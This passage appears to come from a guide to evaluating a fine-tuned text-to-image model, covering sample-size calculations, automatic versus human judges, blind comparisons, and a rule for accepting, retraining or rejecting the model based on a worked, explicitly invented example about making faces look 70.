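The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or 585. A slightly more exact version, used in the table, gives 588, so the developer needs about 590 pictures from each model. On average, about 12 pictures from the base model and 30 from the trained one would have the fault.

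| Share in base model | Share after training | Pictures from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 294 |
| 2% | 10% | 138 |
| 2% | 5% | 588 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 |

Generating 590 pictures from each model takes about 80 minutes at four seconds per picture. A person can check them all in under two hours at five seconds each.

The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, so one picture from each of 590 prompts is much better than ten pictures from each of 59. It also covers only one property. If ten unrelated properties are tested and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% for each property solves this but requires about 1,000 pictures. Even if none of 590 pictures contains nudity, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

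Automatic detectors save time, but they can miss most of what they should count. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compared two automatic methods for recognising values expressed in pictures with human reviewers. One found 19 of the 73 cases that the reviewers marked, and the other found 52 of 97. If a detector found faults at the first method's rate of 26%, a rise from 2% to 5% would appear as a rise from 0.5% to 1.3%, and detecting it would take about 2,300 pictures from each model instead of 590. Detectors can be excellent for more concrete properties. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (2026), which tests pictures for teaching arithmetic, reports almost perfect agreement between people and automatic checks on how many objects a picture shows (a kappa of 0.96). Checking a hundred pictures by hand first gives the developer a rough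 idea of how reliable a detector is, provided that some of the pictures contain the property.

### Blind comparison by people

In a blind comparison, people choose between pictures without knowing which model made them. *FOCUS* (2025) describes a manageable design in which 50 participants each saw 40 pairs of pictures, giving 2,000 judgments. Both pictures in a pair were made from the same prompt. If people really prefer one model 55% of the time, about 780 independent votes are enough to detect it with 80% power, and a 60% preference takes about 190. More votes on the same few pictures help less than votes on new ones, because the test is meant to compare the models' output in general.

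Even when the models' names are hidden, people may learn that the left-hand picture is always from the new model. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) therefore changed which letter stood for which model from one sentence to the next and shuffled the order of the pictures. People can still recognize a fine-tuned model if it has a distinctive style. Comparing one picture from each model also hides a loss of variety, though showing a grid of nine pictures from each partly solves this.

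Human judges are expensive, so developers often use a vision-language model instead. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models agree with people. Three annotators compared each pair of pictures without knowing which models had made them, and the researchers kept 1,000 text-to-image pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% |
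| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| Annotators with one another | 95.3% |

VQAScore asks a vision-language model whether a picture matches its prompt, much like the reward that McAllister and colleagues used.

The gap between automatic judges and people is partly due to how the pairs were selected. Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which nearly all of nine automatic judges agreed and pairs on which people disagreed. In ordinary use, the automatic judges would look better and people, who often disagree, would look worse. But the hard pairs are the relevant ones for a developer checking whether a subtle change was an improvement. The judges also agreed with people less often when the same model had made both pictures, by up to 12 percentage points across the benchmark's tasks. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned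 version is probably similar.

No single automatic score is best for everything. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores with human ratings of how well 2,400 pictures matched their prompts. ImageReward's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.39 for 2D spatial relations to 0.73 for texture, while the LAION score's correlation never exceeded 0.20. Different scores were best for counting and for colour. The pictures came from older generators, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

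Automatic judges do much better when the question is narrow. In *RubricRL* (2025), an OpenAI language model matched human judgments 94.8% of the time when checking whether pictures met specific requirements. If most pictures met most requirements, some of that agreement was easy to get. Still, it seems reasonable to use automatic judges for narrow questions about thousands of pictures and to ask people which pictures they prefer.

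### Accepting, retraining or rejecting the model

Before seeing any results, the developer should set a limit on how much worse each property may get, because almost any side effect looks tolerable next to a big improvement. The model passes only if the whole 95% interval for each change lies within its limit. If finding no significant change were enough, testing fewer pictures would make the model more likely to pass.

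For example, the reward −|â(x) − 70| is highest when the estimated age of a face is 70. The results below are invented, with 600 pictures from each model in each row.

| Property | Limit | Before | After | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age guessed by people | 67 to 73 | 41 | 71 | |
| Deformed faces | 3 points more | 2% | 2.5% | −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Greyscale portraits | 5 points more | 20% | 31% | +6.1 to +15.9 points |
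| Adults when the prompt asks for a child | 3 points more | 1% | 3% | +0.4 to +3.6 points |

People agree that the faces look about 70, which matters more than the estimator's output. The model passes on deformed faces but fails on greyscale portraits. The result for children is undecided, so the developer should generate more pictures. With 2,400 from each model and the same shares, the interval would shrink to between 1.2 and 2.8 points, and the model would pass.

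The rule has three outcomes:

- Accept the model if people confirm the intended change, every property stays within its limit, and blind judges like the new portraits at least as much as those the base model draws when asked for a 70-year-old.
- Retrain it if people confirm the change but a property breaks its limit or the judges prefer the old portraits.
- Reject it, and the reward with it, if the estimator reports 70 but people see faces of 55, or if retraining keeps breaking the same limit.

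If the comparison with a prompted base model shows that asking for a 70-year-old already works as well as fine-tuning, the project can end early, because there is no reason to accept its risks.

In this example, the developer should retrain the model, after checking how many of the base model's portraits of old people are greyscale to decide what to change. If about a third are, the extra greyscale is probably a side effect of making the faces older, and adding a colour term to the reward should fix it. If far fewer are, the estimator may be giving greyscale faces better scores, and the developer should compare its scores for the same portraits with and without colour. After retraining, the developer has to repeat every check with new prompts and seeds, because the correction may have changed something else.
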